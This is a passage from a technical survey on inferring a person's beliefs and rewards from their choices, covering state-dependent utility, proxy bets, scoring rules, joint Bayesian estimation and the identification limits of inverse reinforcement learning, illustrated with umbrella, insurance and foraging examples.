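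*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that the observer can use this idea without knowing how accurate the signals are. The observer needs to know how often the demonstrator makes each choice under two conditions, one with strictly more information than the other. These frequencies identify both the beliefs and a reward whose scale may depend on the state. If the observer already knows how the signals work, one condition is enough. Lu's sense of "more informative" is weaker than David Blackwell's standard one, which requires a better signal to be at least as useful in every possible decision.

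*Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lu, describes a version that combines choices made before and after the signal. This version assumes that the demonstrator updates by Bayes' rule and that signals change beliefs but not tastes.

In the umbrella example, suppose the observer offers umbrellas of different weights, so that carrying one on a dry day costs a chosen multiple of $C$. Before any forecast, the owner accepts multiples up to 1/2, the ratio of $pL$ to $(1-p)C$. After a forecast that the observer doesn't see, the owner accepts multiples up to 2 on some mornings and only up to 1/8 on others. These limits are four times and one quarter of the original, so one forecast must favor rain by 4 to 1 and the other dry weather by 4 to 1. Since the probabilities of the two forecasts add up to 1 in each kind of weather, the forecast must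 be right 80% of the time. The owner accepts an umbrella of the usual weight only when the forecast is rain, so if this happens on 38% of mornings, the prior is again 0.3.

This calculation treats the real frequency of each forecast as the frequency the owner expects. An owner who thinks it rains on half of all days, when it really rains on 30%, would accept the same umbrellas on the same mornings if $L=C/2$. The observer would wrongly infer a prior of 0.3.

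The method also requires many independent choices. Lu suggests using it to find biases in hiring, lending and medical advice, where such records exist. For example, a manager who rejects applicants from some group may doubt that they would do the job well, or may not want them around. Comparing hundreds of decisions made with more and with less information about the applicants could separate these explanations. But as Tsakas points out, an observer can't collect frequencies for an event that happens only once, such as an election or one man's recovery from an illness.

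### Selling information

An observer can also learn from what people will pay for a forecast. Let $C=1$, with payments measured in the same units. Without a forecast, both umbrella owners would leave the umbrella at home, with an expected loss of $pL$. A perfect forecast removes the whole loss, so each owner would pay up to $pL$ for it. This is 0.35 for the owner with a prior of 0.3 and $L=7/6$, and 0.25 for the owner with a prior of 0.5 and $L=1/2$.

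But this difference disappears if the value of the payment depends on the weather. The factors that turned the first owner's reward into the second's were 3/7 for rain and 1 for dry weather. Suppose they apply to money too, so that a dollar is worth only 3/7 as much to the second owner on a rainy day as on a dry one. The second owner then expects each dollar to cost them

$$0.5\times\tfrac37+0.5\times1=\tfrac57$$

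of a unit of reward, and will pay $0.25/(5/7)=0.35$ dollars, the same as the first. Other forecasts wouldn't help, because buying information is one more choice among options whose outcomes depend on the weather, and the rescaling covers all such choices.

The assumption of constant value could be more plausible if the owner washed dishes tonight instead of paying money. Paying money tonight leaves the owner less to spend tomorrow, when it may be rainy or dry, whereas the dishes are done before tomorrow's weather arrives. The observer would still have to measure $C$ in dishes, perhaps by asking how many the owner would wash to avoid carrying an umbrella on a day that is certain to be dry. The same question about a day that is certain to be wet would measure $L$. The observer could then calculate the prior from the switch at 2 to 1 without selling any forecasts.

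Prices can also reveal how the owner interprets a forecast, even if the value of money depends on the weather. The owner who thinks forecasters exaggerate rain therefore also reads a 4-to-1 forecast of dry weather as 8 to 1. The table gives the highest price each owner would pay if a unit of payment is always worth the same.

| Owner | Perfect forecast | Forecast that is right 80% of the time | Second price as a share of the first |
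|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.3, $L=7/6$ | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Prior 0.5, $L=1/2$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prior 0.5, $L=1$, thinks forecasters exaggerate rain | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

If the value of money varies with the weather, both of an owner's prices change by the same factor and the last column stays the same. Anyone who takes the forecast at face value and switches at 2 to 1 has a share of 0.40, whatever their prior. An observer who sees a share of 0.47 can therefore conclude that the owner doesn't take the forecast at face value, but still can't separate the owner's prior from the reward.

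How much a person would pay to keep options open provides similar information. Suppose that in the evening the owner can leave the umbrella at the office, pack it in a bag they must carry, or put it by the door and decide in the morning. Someone who expects no forecast gains nothing by waiting. The owner with a prior of 0.3 who expects a forecast that is right 80% of the time would pay 0.14 to wait, because waiting lowers their expected loss from 0.35 to 0.21.

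*A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger et al., 2014) studies choices between *menus*, which are sets of options that a person will choose from later, after receiving information that the observer never sees. It shows that preferences over menus identify a unique probability distribution over the beliefs the person expects to hold when choosing from the menu. For a Bayesian, the average of these beliefs is the prior. However, the paper measures payoffs in units of utility that are worth the same in every state, so the result does not solve the problem of state-dependent utility.

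Menu choices can also show whether people misjudge how much they will learn. *Random Choice and Private Information* explains that an observer can calculate the value of a set of options from how often the person later chooses each one, and compare it with the value the person placed on the set beforehand. If the owner with a prior of 0.3 pays 0.35 to decide in the morning, they expect a perfect forecast. If they then make each choice as often as someone whose forecast is right 80% of the time, they overestimated the forecast's accuracy.

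These calculations assume that people value information only for the decisions it improves. Someone at risk of a serious disease may refuse a free test because they would rather not know the result. An observer who ignored this motive would conclude that the person expected to learn nothing useful from the test.

### Betting on a related event

The wife in the insurance example may value money more if her husband recovers, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is. Tsakas proposes having her bet on a second event, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose her husband takes part in a drug trial. He has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, and she doesn't know which he got. The observer offers her two bets on whether he got the drug. One counts only if he recovers, and the other only if he stays paralyzed. Each bet pays in only one state of his health,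 so it doesn't matter whether a dollar is worth more to her in one state than in the other.

Suppose the bets reveal that she gives a probability of 0.6 to his having received the drug if he recovers, and 0.45 if he doesn't. Let $x$ be her probability that he recovers. If she accepts that he had a 50% chance of the drug, then

$$0.6\,x+0.45\,(1-x)=0.5,$$

so $x=1/3$.

This is her belief given that he is in the trial. If she thinks the placebo does nothing, her belief about his chances without the trial is the same as her belief given the placebo, which is $(1/3\times0.4)/0.5=4/15$, or about 27%. In another version of the example, Tsakas replaces the drug with a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery. In that version the trial doesn't change the husband's chances, so 1/3 would be her prior belief that he recovers. Once an observer knows her belief, the observer can infer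 from her insurance choices how much more a dollar is worth to her in one state than in the other.

The method rests on four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he recovered, she must not care whether he got the drug, which would be false if the drug had lasting side effects.
- Some result of the proxy must leave her original belief unchanged, as the placebo does if she doesn't believe in placebo effects.
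- She must accept the announced odds of 50%.
- She must think that the drug affects his chances.

Her choices can test the last condition if the first one holds, but they can't test the other three.

Doubts about the odds cause the largest errors when the two conditional probabilities are close together. If she suspects that he had a 55% chance of the drug, the same two bets imply that she gives recovery a probability of 2/3, twice what the observer infers. Tsakas's example uses conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which imply a belief of 25% within the trial and 10% given the placebo. With those numbers, the same suspicion would raise the belief within the trial only to 37.5%. Economists have a similar problem with weak instruments when they use instrumental variables to estimate causes. Tsakas compares proxies to these variables because both replace a doubtful assumption about one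 variable with a more plausible assumption about another.

If no suitable drug or gene exists, the observer can construct a proxy. Tsakas suggests asking a group of doctors for predictions and putting a green ball in an urn for each who predicts recovery and a red ball for each who predicts paralysis. The observer then adds more balls, half green and half red, that don't represent predictions, and draws one ball from the urn. The wife sees its color and learns what share of the balls of that color represent real predictions. She bets on whether the drawn ball represents a real prediction, again separately for recovery and for paralysis. Her opinion of the doctors doesn't matter as long as she thinks their predictions contain some information.

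Unlike Drèze's approach, this method does not require the wife to have any influence over her husband's recovery. Baccelli also argues that an observer can solve the problem of state-dependent utility without such influence. But the method does require the wife to think carefully about conditional probabilities. Tsakas acknowledges that people make mistakes when they update their beliefs or reason about hypothetical cases, and that an experimenter would have to account for this.

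### Asking people what they believe

Manski argued that economists should ask people to state their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on choices. Tsakas cites Delavande's 2008 research on birth control as an example. If researchers know how likely a woman thinks she is to get pregnant with each method, they can use her choice of method to infer how she values the possible outcomes. They can then predict how she would respond to a new policy.

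The umbrella owner's answer would be just as useful. If the owner puts the chance of rain at 30%, the switch at 2 to 1 gives $L=7C/6$. People often round such answers. If the owner rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, 30% could mean anything from 25% to 35%, which puts $L/C$ between about 0.93 and 1.5. That is still much more informative than a record that allows any positive ratio.

People have little reason to think hard about an unpaid question, and some may prefer to sound hopeful, so experimenters often pay for accuracy. The most popular scheme, the *quadratic scoring rule*, pays a fixed amount minus a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who maximizes expected money does best by reporting the probability they believe.

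But these payments bring back the problem of state-dependent utility. If the wife believes that her husband will recover with probability $x$, and a dollar is worth $g$ times as much to her if he does, her best report $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=g\,\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

With $x=1/3$ and $g=2$, she reports 50%. Tsakas shows that most other ways of paying for accurate reports have the same flaw, because each report is a choice among bets on the event. In 1999, Karni proposed payments so large that the person's other stakes become negligible. Such payments would be extremely expensive, and hypothetical payments might not produce the same answers.

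This matters for research on wishful thinking. People tend to report better chances for the candidate they support, and researchers usually conclude that people's hopes have influenced their beliefs. Tsakas points out that part of the difference may come from how much people value the payment under each outcome. A supporter who thinks the race is even, and to whom a dollar is worth 50% more if their candidate wins, will report a 60% chance of winning. If a dollar is instead worth more after a defeat, perhaps because the supporter would spend it on cheering themselves up, the report will be below 50% and researchers will underestimate wishful thinking.

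### Choosing which data to collect

Before collecting data, the observer should check whether the competing explanations call for different decisions. For example, the umbrella owners with priors of 0.3 and 0.5 need different advice only when the forecast favors rain by between 2 to 1 and about 4.7 to 1. If forecasts almost never fall in that range, more data would rarely change the advice.

If the decisions do differ and the demonstrator is willing to answer questions, the observer should next consider whether money might be worth more to the demonstrator in one state than in another. It probably isn't for the umbrella owner, so the observer can learn the prior cheaply by offering a small payment for an accurate report of the chance of rain. A paid report from the wife could be badly misleading. An unpaid question avoids that distortion and costs almost nothing, but bets on a proxy are worth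 the extra trouble if the observer needs a precise answer or suspects she won't be candid.

An observer who can't question the demonstrator has to rely on new environments and on signals. Both work best for people who make the same choice often enough to learn the odds, such as a commuter with ten years on the same route, and much less well for a first-time home buyer. The observer should look for a large change in the environment and leave out the period just after it. If the demonstrator has more information for some decisions than for others, Lu's method can use that difference without a record of the signals. For a decision that someone makes only once, the observer will probably have to settle for a range of explanations.

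It is useful to check any method against a second one that relies on a different assumption, because methods that share an assumption can agree and both be wrong. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the wife will infer a 90% chance of recovery from both her insurance choice and a paid report. Her bets on the drug in the example from Tsakas give 10% without that assumption. The disagreement shows that at least one assumption is false but not which one, so the observer should also ask whether she accepted the announced odds of receiving the drug.

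## Estimating rewards and beliefs together

An observer who can't collect new data can still try to infer rewards and beliefs together from an existing record, which is called *joint estimation*. The observer models how a demonstrator with given rewards and beliefs would act, then calculates the *likelihood* of each combination, meaning the probability that such a demonstrator would have produced the recorded actions. Some methods return the combination with the highest likelihood. Bayesian methods multiply each combination's likelihood by a prior probability and use the results to give the probability of every combination. This prior is the observer's opinion about the demonstrator, separate from the demonstrator's own prior about the world.

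Combinations of rewards and beliefs that produce the same behavior have the same likelihood. If a method picks one of them, the choice must depend on something other than the recorded behavior.

### What picks a point on the curve

Take an umbrella owner who misjudges the strength of each forecast by a random factor and then does what seems best. Let $G(\lambda k)$ be the probability that the owner carries the umbrella when the forecast favors rain by $\lambda$ to 1, and let $a_t$ be 1 on mornings when they carry it and 0 on other mornings. The likelihood of the whole record is

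$$\prod_t G(\lambda_t k)^{a_t}\,\bigl[1-G(\lambda_t k)\bigr]^{1-a_t},\qquad k=\frac{p\,L}{(1-p)\,C}.$$

The owner's prior $p$ and the ratio $L/C$ appear only inside $k$. From a long record, we can estimate very precisely that $k$ is 1/2, but every pair of $p$ and $L/C$ that gives this value has the same high likelihood. These pairs form a curve, which includes $p=0.3$ with $L/C=7/6$, $p=0.5$ with $L/C=1/2$, and $p=0.1$ with $L/C=4.5$.

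For any two points $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ on the curve, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\theta_1\mid\text{record})}{P(\theta_2\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\theta_1)}{P(\text{record}\mid\theta_2)}\cdot\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}=\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)},$$

because the two likelihoods are equal and cancel. An observer who began by thinking $\theta_1$ twice as plausible as $\theta_2$ will still think so after any number of mornings. A hundred times as much data would make the estimate of $k$ about ten times as precise and leave this ratio where it was.

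Suppose the observer starts by treating all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and likewise all values of $L/C$ from 0 to 2. After an unlimited record, their average estimate of $p$ is 40%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If they had allowed $L/C$ to go up to 10 instead, the average would be 22%. Both ranges seem reasonable for an observer who doesn't know $L/C$, but the first makes the owner's estimated probability of rain nearly twice as high as the second.

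Leaving out the prior doesn't help, because a search for the highest likelihood still has to stop somewhere on the curve. A program could adjust the log odds of $p$ and the logarithm of $L/C$, always moving in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. If it starts from $p=0.5$ and $L=C$, it stops at $p=0.41$ and $L=0.71C$. If it starts from $p=0.2$ and $L=4C$, it stops at $p=0.15$ and $L=2.8C$. The two starting points have the same likelihood, and so do the two answers.

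A well-informed prior can still be useful. The observer might base it on surveys about how much people mind getting wet, or ask a language model which explanation is more plausible. But the observer can't tell from the umbrella record whether that prior is right for this owner.

### Ignorance and temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies the Bayesian approach to people who may have false beliefs, give in to temptation, or both. It models a softmax demonstrator whose rewards, beliefs and noise are unknown. The demonstrator may also value a reward $d$ steps away at $1/(1+\kappa d)$ of its full worth, where $\kappa$ is unknown too. With $\kappa=1$ per day, someone takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. The same person prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but switches to the \$100 when day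 30 comes.

Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee such changes of mind from people who don't. A *naive* walker sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way, and goes in. A *sophisticated* walker expects this to happen and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

In one example, someone makes three trips, eating at the donut store twice and at the café once. An observer whose model leaves out temptation infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. If the model includes temptation, the observer gives a probability of only 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That probability depends on the observer's prior, and it rises when Evans and colleagues give very noisy behavior a lower prior probability.

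The calculation also relies on a normative assumption about which reward counts as the person's preference. Evans and colleagues use the undiscounted reward, so they count it as a mistake when a walker heads for the café and ends up with a donut. Someone who thinks people reveal their real preferences when the donuts are in front of them would conclude from the same trips that the walker prefers the donut.

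More explanations fit the same behavior if the person may be ignorant of some facts. If a noodle shop is closed, someone who takes the longer route may be avoiding donuts, or may want noodles and not know about the closure. If the walker is confident that the shop is open, the route is most probable when they like noodles a lot. If they think it is closed, their liking for noodles doesn't affect the probability of the route, so the observer can't learn from the route how much they like noodles. Evans and colleagues treat all values within fixed limits as equally likely in advance. As with the umbrella, those limits affect how probable each explanation is.

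Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judgment. They showed 120 people one of the two routes, told them that the walker had accurate knowledge, and let them see two earlier trips to the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to or avoiding temptation, and lower ratings to explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk. Evans and colleagues also report that people recognize when a short record is ambiguous and offer several explanations, and that the model can reproduce this range.

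The walkers in these experiments are drawings on a grid with no real preferences, so the agreement can't show that the model's inferences are accurate. It does suggest that the model contains some of the assumptions people share when they interpret each other.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also models human judgment, treating it as a joint inference about what someone wants, believes and sees. Suppose a student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. From this one walk, most people would guess that the student was hoping for a third kind of food and thought it might be behind the building.

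This guess assumes that the student dislikes walking and values a truck's food the same wherever the truck is parked. Otherwise, the student may just like Korean food and enjoy the walk. Even with both assumptions, the detour shows only that the possible gain was worth the walk. A 20% chance of finding food worth 10 more than the Korean lunch justifies the same detour as a 50% chance of finding food worth 4 more.

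### Recovering a forager's mistakes

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) say in *Inverse Rational Control* that the hidden facts in Baker and colleagues' model stay fixed until the person sees them. Animals looking for food, however, face facts that keep changing. Wu and colleagues study animals that act optimally given their beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. *Inverse rational control* is their name for inferring both these beliefs and the animal's rewards.

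The method's test case is a simulated animal that moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears at random. Colors on the boxes give it an unreliable clue to whether food is inside. The animal gains 1 for food and 0.2 for resting halfway between the boxes, and loses 0.3 for opening a box and 0.2 for each move. It knows how the task works but has some of the numbers wrong. In one box, for example, food appears with a probability of 0.15 per step and disappears with a probability of 0.05, while the animal assumes 0.2 and 0.1.

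Wu and colleagues recovered values close to the animal's own from 5,000 steps of colors and actions. The estimates overstated both the animal's optimism about finding food and its penalty for opening a box. These errors partly offset each other, because the higher penalty kept the added optimism from making the animal open boxes too often. A second simulated animal with the estimated values behaved much like the original. Wu and colleagues count this as a success, but it also shows that different mixtures of optimism and penalty can produce quite similar behavior.

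They expect more data to reduce these errors, which is reasonable in this task. Just after emptying a box, the animal knows the box is empty, whatever it assumes about how quickly food reappears. How often it immediately reopens the box therefore depends mainly on the cost of opening and the noise in its choices. Later, its choices also depend on its beliefs.

The estimates also depend on Wu and colleagues' assumption that food is worth 1 in both boxes at all times, which excludes rewards whose scale changes with the state. Without this assumption, an observer could also explain an animal's frequent visits to one box by supposing that the food there is tastier.

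In the foraging test, the observer could see the colors. More often, part of the signal is inside the animal's nervous system, where no observer can record it. Two papers titled *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019; Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) address this harder problem using a virtual-reality task. A target called a firefly flashes briefly on the ground, and the animal gets a reward if it stops close enough to where the firefly was. The animal has no landmarks, so it must use the way the ground texture seems to move to judge how far it has gone.

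Daptardar and colleagues fill in each missing signal with its most likely value, while Kwon and colleagues average over 50 simulated sequences of signals. Both groups first train neural networks to perform the task well for a range of possible rewards and beliefs, then search for the combination that makes the recorded movements most probable. In tests on simulated animals, both methods recover rewards and beliefs close to the true ones.

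Daptardar and colleagues call estimating rewards and beliefs together "in general, an ill-posed problem" that becomes solvable once the model is constrained enough. For example, an animal that keeps stopping short of its target may overestimate its own speed, or it may dislike effort and stop as soon as it thinks it is close enough. If it overestimates its speed by 10%, it stops about 18 cm short of a target 2 meters away and 36 cm short of one 4 meters away. If it avoids effort instead, it stops roughly the same distance short of both, as long as each meter takes the same effort. But an effort-averse animal that gets tired may also stop farther short of distant targets, so the observer can separate the two explanations only by assuming that the animal's dislike of effort has a simple form.

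These recovery tests show that the search works and that the model's parameters can be told apart at the values tested. They don't show that real animals fit the model, because the simulated animals come from the model. Daptardar and colleagues note that a good fit to real data would not imply that the animal's policy belongs to the class they consider.

An observer in the umbrella example who wrongly assumes $L=C$ could pass the same kind of test perfectly. Simulated owners with $L=C$ and priors of 20%, 30% and 40% switch at 4 to 1, 2.3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and the observer can calculate each prior exactly from those odds. But the observer would still infer a prior of 33% for a real owner with a prior of 50% and $L=C/2$.

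### Learning beliefs where the reward is known

An observer may be able to learn someone's beliefs in one task and use them to infer the rewards in another. In Hong and colleagues' landing game, for example, an observer who knows where the landing pad is can tell from a player's steering how strong the player thinks gravity is. The observer can then use that belief to work out where the player is aiming on a level with no marked pad.

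Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed this approach in 2018. Wu and colleagues point out that it applies only to demonstrators who can see the full state. It also works only if the player wants to land on the pad and has the same idea of gravity on every level. If the player were trying to crash, the observer would badly misjudge the player's beliefs about physics.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, including its biases. They assumed either that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Assuming near-optimality rules out the person who always picks the worst action. Known rewards can rule out that person too, provided that people plan the same way in tasks where the observer doesn't know the reward. Under the same assumption, known rewards can also rule out a planner that ignores the reward, if the person's behavior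 changes when the known reward does.

People who judge a robot's behavior can also have false beliefs about what its actions do. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) studies reward learning from such people. For example, someone who thinks a delivery robot can cross gravel may give it a low rating for taking a longer paved route. An observer who assumes this person knows the robot would get stuck could conclude that the person would rather have the robot get stuck than arrive late.

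### Using a deadline to separate beliefs from rewards

Economists have also looked for conditions under which a record of choices is enough on its own. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, prove that an observer can identify a softmax demonstrator's rewards and beliefs from how their choices change as a deadline approaches. With a noise scale of 1, the choice between actions $a$ and $a'$ at time $t$ satisfies

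$$\ln\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a'\mid s)}=r(s,a)-r(s,a')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[q(s'\mid s,a)-q(s'\mid s,a')\bigr]V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $q$ is what the demonstrator believes about the next state and $V_{t+1}$ is the long-run value of being in that state. Rewards and beliefs stay the same from year to year, but the values change because less time remains. Subtracting the equation for one year from the equation for the next removes the rewards, so only beliefs and future values can explain why the choices changed. A second equation describes how the values change, and the two together give the beliefs.

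The calculation is simplest when the observer sees the final choice. Suppose women decide each year whether to work, their household income is either low or high, and 40% of those with low income and 70% of those with high income work in their last year before retirement. If not working is worth 0, then working is worth −0.41 with a low income and 0.85 with a high one. Starting the last year with a high income is therefore worth 0.69 more than starting it with a low one. Now suppose that 45% of low-income women worked a year earlier. The logarithm of their odds of working was 0.205 higher than in the last year, and with a discount factor of 0.95, they must have thought that working would raise their chance of a high income by

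$$\frac{0.205}{0.95\times0.693}\approx 31\text{ percentage points}.$$

That figure assumes that not working has the same reward at every income. If the reward for a year at home is 1 higher for a woman with a high income, perhaps because she can afford to enjoy it, the same choices imply a belief of only 13 points. Rewards that change over time cause a similar error. If the reward for working fell by 0.1 in the final year because the women were getting tired of it, the correct figure would be 16 points.

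An and colleagues' main theorem, for an observer who doesn't see the final period, needs several restrictions:

- The observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise.
- Rewards and beliefs don't change over time, so people don't learn.
- One action is worth 0 in every state.
- The observer already knows what people believe about one action in at least one state.
- Beliefs differ enough between actions, and choices change enough over time, for the equations to have a single solution.

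With $J$ states, the observer needs $2J$ consecutive periods of data. If the observer knows what people believe about one action in every state, $J+1$ periods are enough. The observer can use the data to test whether the choices change enough, but can't test most of the other restrictions.

If there is no deadline, choices in each state don't change over time, so An and colleagues use a second state variable instead. People must predict this variable correctly, it must move independently of the one they may be wrong about, and the reward must be linear in it. Suppose the variable is a national wage index, and each equal increase in the index changes a worker's reward for working by the same amount. Any curvature in the log odds of working must then come from what the worker expects in the future, which lets the observer infer the worker's beliefs. If the reward itself is nonlinear, the observer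 will mistake its curvature for an effect of beliefs.

An and colleagues test their method on simulated people. When these people have false beliefs, assuming rational expectations gives errors of 27%, 40% and 22% in the three rewards, and the errors remain as the sample grows from 300 people to 2,500. Their method recovers the rewards well. It also works when beliefs are accurate, though with larger standard errors.

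An and colleagues then apply their method to women aged 39 to 60 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. They divide household income into three groups, treat 60 as the end of working life, and assume that high-income households with a working wife predict their income correctly. They estimate that working women in the middle group see a 55.6% chance of staying there next year, when the actual chance is 92.1%. They calculate that accurate beliefs would raise the share of low-income women who work at age 55 from 45.9% to 47.5%, and would make high-income women about 6% less likely to work. They suggest that telling low-income women how incomes actually change might lead more of them to take jobs.

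The women are unlikely to have been so wrong. The middle group runs from \$17,000 to \$150,000, so a household could lose most of its income and still be in it. Women in their forties and fifties have also had decades to see how steady their income is. More likely, their willingness to work changes with age, as their health gets worse or their parents need care. The model assumes that tastes are constant, so such changes would show up in its estimates of beliefs about income. In the tennis study, Anderson and colleagues rejected a planner because it implied beliefs that were too far from the truth, and the same reasoning counts against assuming constant tastes here.

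*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) makes nearly the opposite assumption about beliefs. It studies how the knowledge of doctors who decide which patients receive donated livers has changed over the years. In its model, the true benefit of a transplant is a weighted sum of features of the patient and the organ, and the weights never change. The doctors don't know the weights and learn about them from results that the observer can't see. One version of the model assumes that the doctors learn by Bayes' rule, and another assumes only that their beliefs change smoothly.

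Hüyük and colleagues suggest using the method to check whether a new medical guideline changed what doctors consider important. But because the model has fixed weights, it treats every lasting change in behavior as learning. If doctors began to put more value on fairness to patients who had waited longest, the method would attribute this to the discovery of a medical benefit. An observer who sees choices change must decide in advance whether tastes, beliefs or an approaching deadline caused the change.

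### Testing a joint estimate before trusting it

An observer can find many of these problems by simulation, without collecting new data. Acerbi and colleagues tested their models of perception this way. The observer picks several combinations of rewards and beliefs and, for each one, simulates as many choices as the real record contains. The observer then runs the estimation method from several starting points and checks whether it recovers the combination. The combinations should include some known to be hard to separate, such as a prior of 0.3 with $L/C=7/6$ and a prior of 0.5 with $L/C=1/2$.

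If the umbrella owner follows softmax with a known noise scale equal to $C$, 100 mornings with a 4-to-1 forecast would typically favor the correct explanation by only about 1.4 to 1. After 1,000 mornings, the odds would be about 30 to 1. The simulation would show an observer with a three-month record that the record is too short to separate the explanations reliably, even if the model is right.

Plotting the likelihood along the known trade-offs also helps. For the umbrella, this is the curve where $k=1/2$. Wu and colleagues instead plot theirs along the two directions in which their search moved most. A search that climbs the likelihood isn't driven along a flat direction, so their kind of plot can show a sharp peak and miss a flat ridge. Daptardar and colleagues calculate their error bars from the curvature of the likelihood. This would reveal a ridge as a very wide interval if the calculation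 covered all the parameters together, but it gives no error bar for an assumed value, such as the worth of a piece of food.

An observer using a Bayesian method should also repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. If doubling the allowed range of a reward greatly changes the inferred belief, that belief came largely from the choice of range.

The most demanding test is to simulate people who don't fit the model. Suppose an umbrella owner misjudges forecasts by a random factor that is equally likely to exaggerate or understate them. The owner carries the umbrella on 20%, 50% and 80% of mornings after forecasts of 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. An observer who assumes softmax can fit these percentages exactly only with a prior of 1/3, $L=C$ and a noise scale of $0.24C$. The observer would get this answer whether the owner's true prior was 0.3 or 0.5, because an owner with either prior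 can produce the same percentages.

The observer could not tell from those three numbers that the model is wrong, but might be able to tell from choices made after a much stronger forecast. At 100 to 1, the fitted model predicts that the owner leaves the umbrella at home about 2% of the time, while an owner whose misjudgments follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale would almost never do so. The observer would need hundreds of such mornings to notice the difference, and would still not know the owner's prior after learning that the softmax model was wrong.

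## Reporting the set of rewards that the behavior leaves open

An observer who can't find out which explanation is right can keep all of them. The observer first decides which beliefs and observation models are admissible, for example only those that match how often it really rains. The set then contains every reward that fits the behavior together with some admissible belief. The observer can report anything true of every reward in the set as a finding, and give a range for anything that varies.

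### An inequality that holds whatever the signals were

The observer's record pairs each day's weather with the umbrella owner's choice. The owner carried the umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, and the observer never saw a forecast. In *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, Caplin and Martin (2011) show that someone who maximizes expected reward can't do better on average by replacing one action with another every time they chose it. If the owner would have done better on average by leaving the umbrella at home on all the days they took it, they were not maximizing expected reward.

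To derive this, start with the comparison that a maximizer's choice of $a$ over $a'$ reveals after a single signal $z$:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,O(z\mid s)\,\bigl[r(s,a)-r(s,a')\bigr]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Multiply this by the probability of taking $a$ after $z$, and add up the results for all signals. In each state, the signal probabilities then combine into $\pi(a\mid s)$, the frequency of $a$ in that state, which the observer knows. The result is

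$$\sum_s p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\bigl[r(s,a)-r(s,a')\bigr]\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for all } a,a'.$$

The inequalities no longer contain the signals. Any reward that satisfies the inequalities fits the record, because under that reward it is optimal to follow a private signal that recommends the recorded actions. The inequalities are also linear in the reward, so *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* treats the search for a suitable reward as a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

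Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the owner knows this. The owner then carries the umbrella in the rain on 24% of all days and in dry weather on 14%. They get wet on 6% and correctly leave the umbrella at home on 56%. Neither wholesale switch can be an improvement, so

$$0.24\,L\ \ge\ 0.14\,C,\qquad 0.06\,L\ \le\ 0.56\,C,$$

which puts $L/C$ between 0.58 and 9.33. This holds whether the owner used a phone, a barometer or a sore knee.

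If the observer doesn't know the owner's prior $p$, the same steps give

$$\frac{1-p}{4p}\ \le\ \frac LC\ \le\ \frac{4(1-p)}{p}.$$

Every positive ratio satisfies this for some prior, so the record does not constrain $L/C$. If the owner tells the observer that their prior is 30%, rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, the range narrows again to between 0.46 and 12.

The observer learns most about $L/C$ from owners who know little about the weather. An owner who carried the umbrella on half of wet days and half of dry days would have to be indifferent between carrying it and leaving it, and $L/C$ would be exactly 7/3. If the owner carried it on 60% of wet days and 40% of dry days, $L/C$ would lie between 1.6 and 3.5. An owner who was never wrong could have any ratio, because the ratio affects choices only when the owner has to risk one mistake to avoid the other.

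Caplin and Martin call rational expectations their central assumption, and the derivation relies on it in the step that sums over signals. If the owner's beliefs are inaccurate, the range can exclude the owner's true ratio. For example, an owner with a prior of 0.5 and $L=C/2$, who follows a forecast that is right 80% of the time, produces this same record. But an observer who assumes a prior of 0.3 reports a range that starts at 0.58, which excludes this owner's ratio of 0.5. An owner who knows how often it rains but thinks the forecast is right 95% of the time could produce the record with any ratio from 0.12 to 44.

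The same reasoning limits how little the owner can have known. *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (2024) proves that observed behavior puts a lower bound on how informative people's signals were, measured by how much they reduce the variance of the state. If the umbrella owner has an accurate prior of 0.3, the signals must have removed at least 32% of the variance. They may have removed more, since people don't act on everything they know.

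### Predicting choices when the information is unknown

Observers often want a prediction more than the reward itself. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, assume that the observer knows the rewards but not what people know, and calculate every prediction that fits the record. They imagine that the person made the old choice and the new one at the same time, with the same information. The joint frequencies of the old action, the new action and the state must match the record, and switching either action must not make the person better off. These conditions are also linear, so the observer can calculate the highest and lowest value of any prediction.

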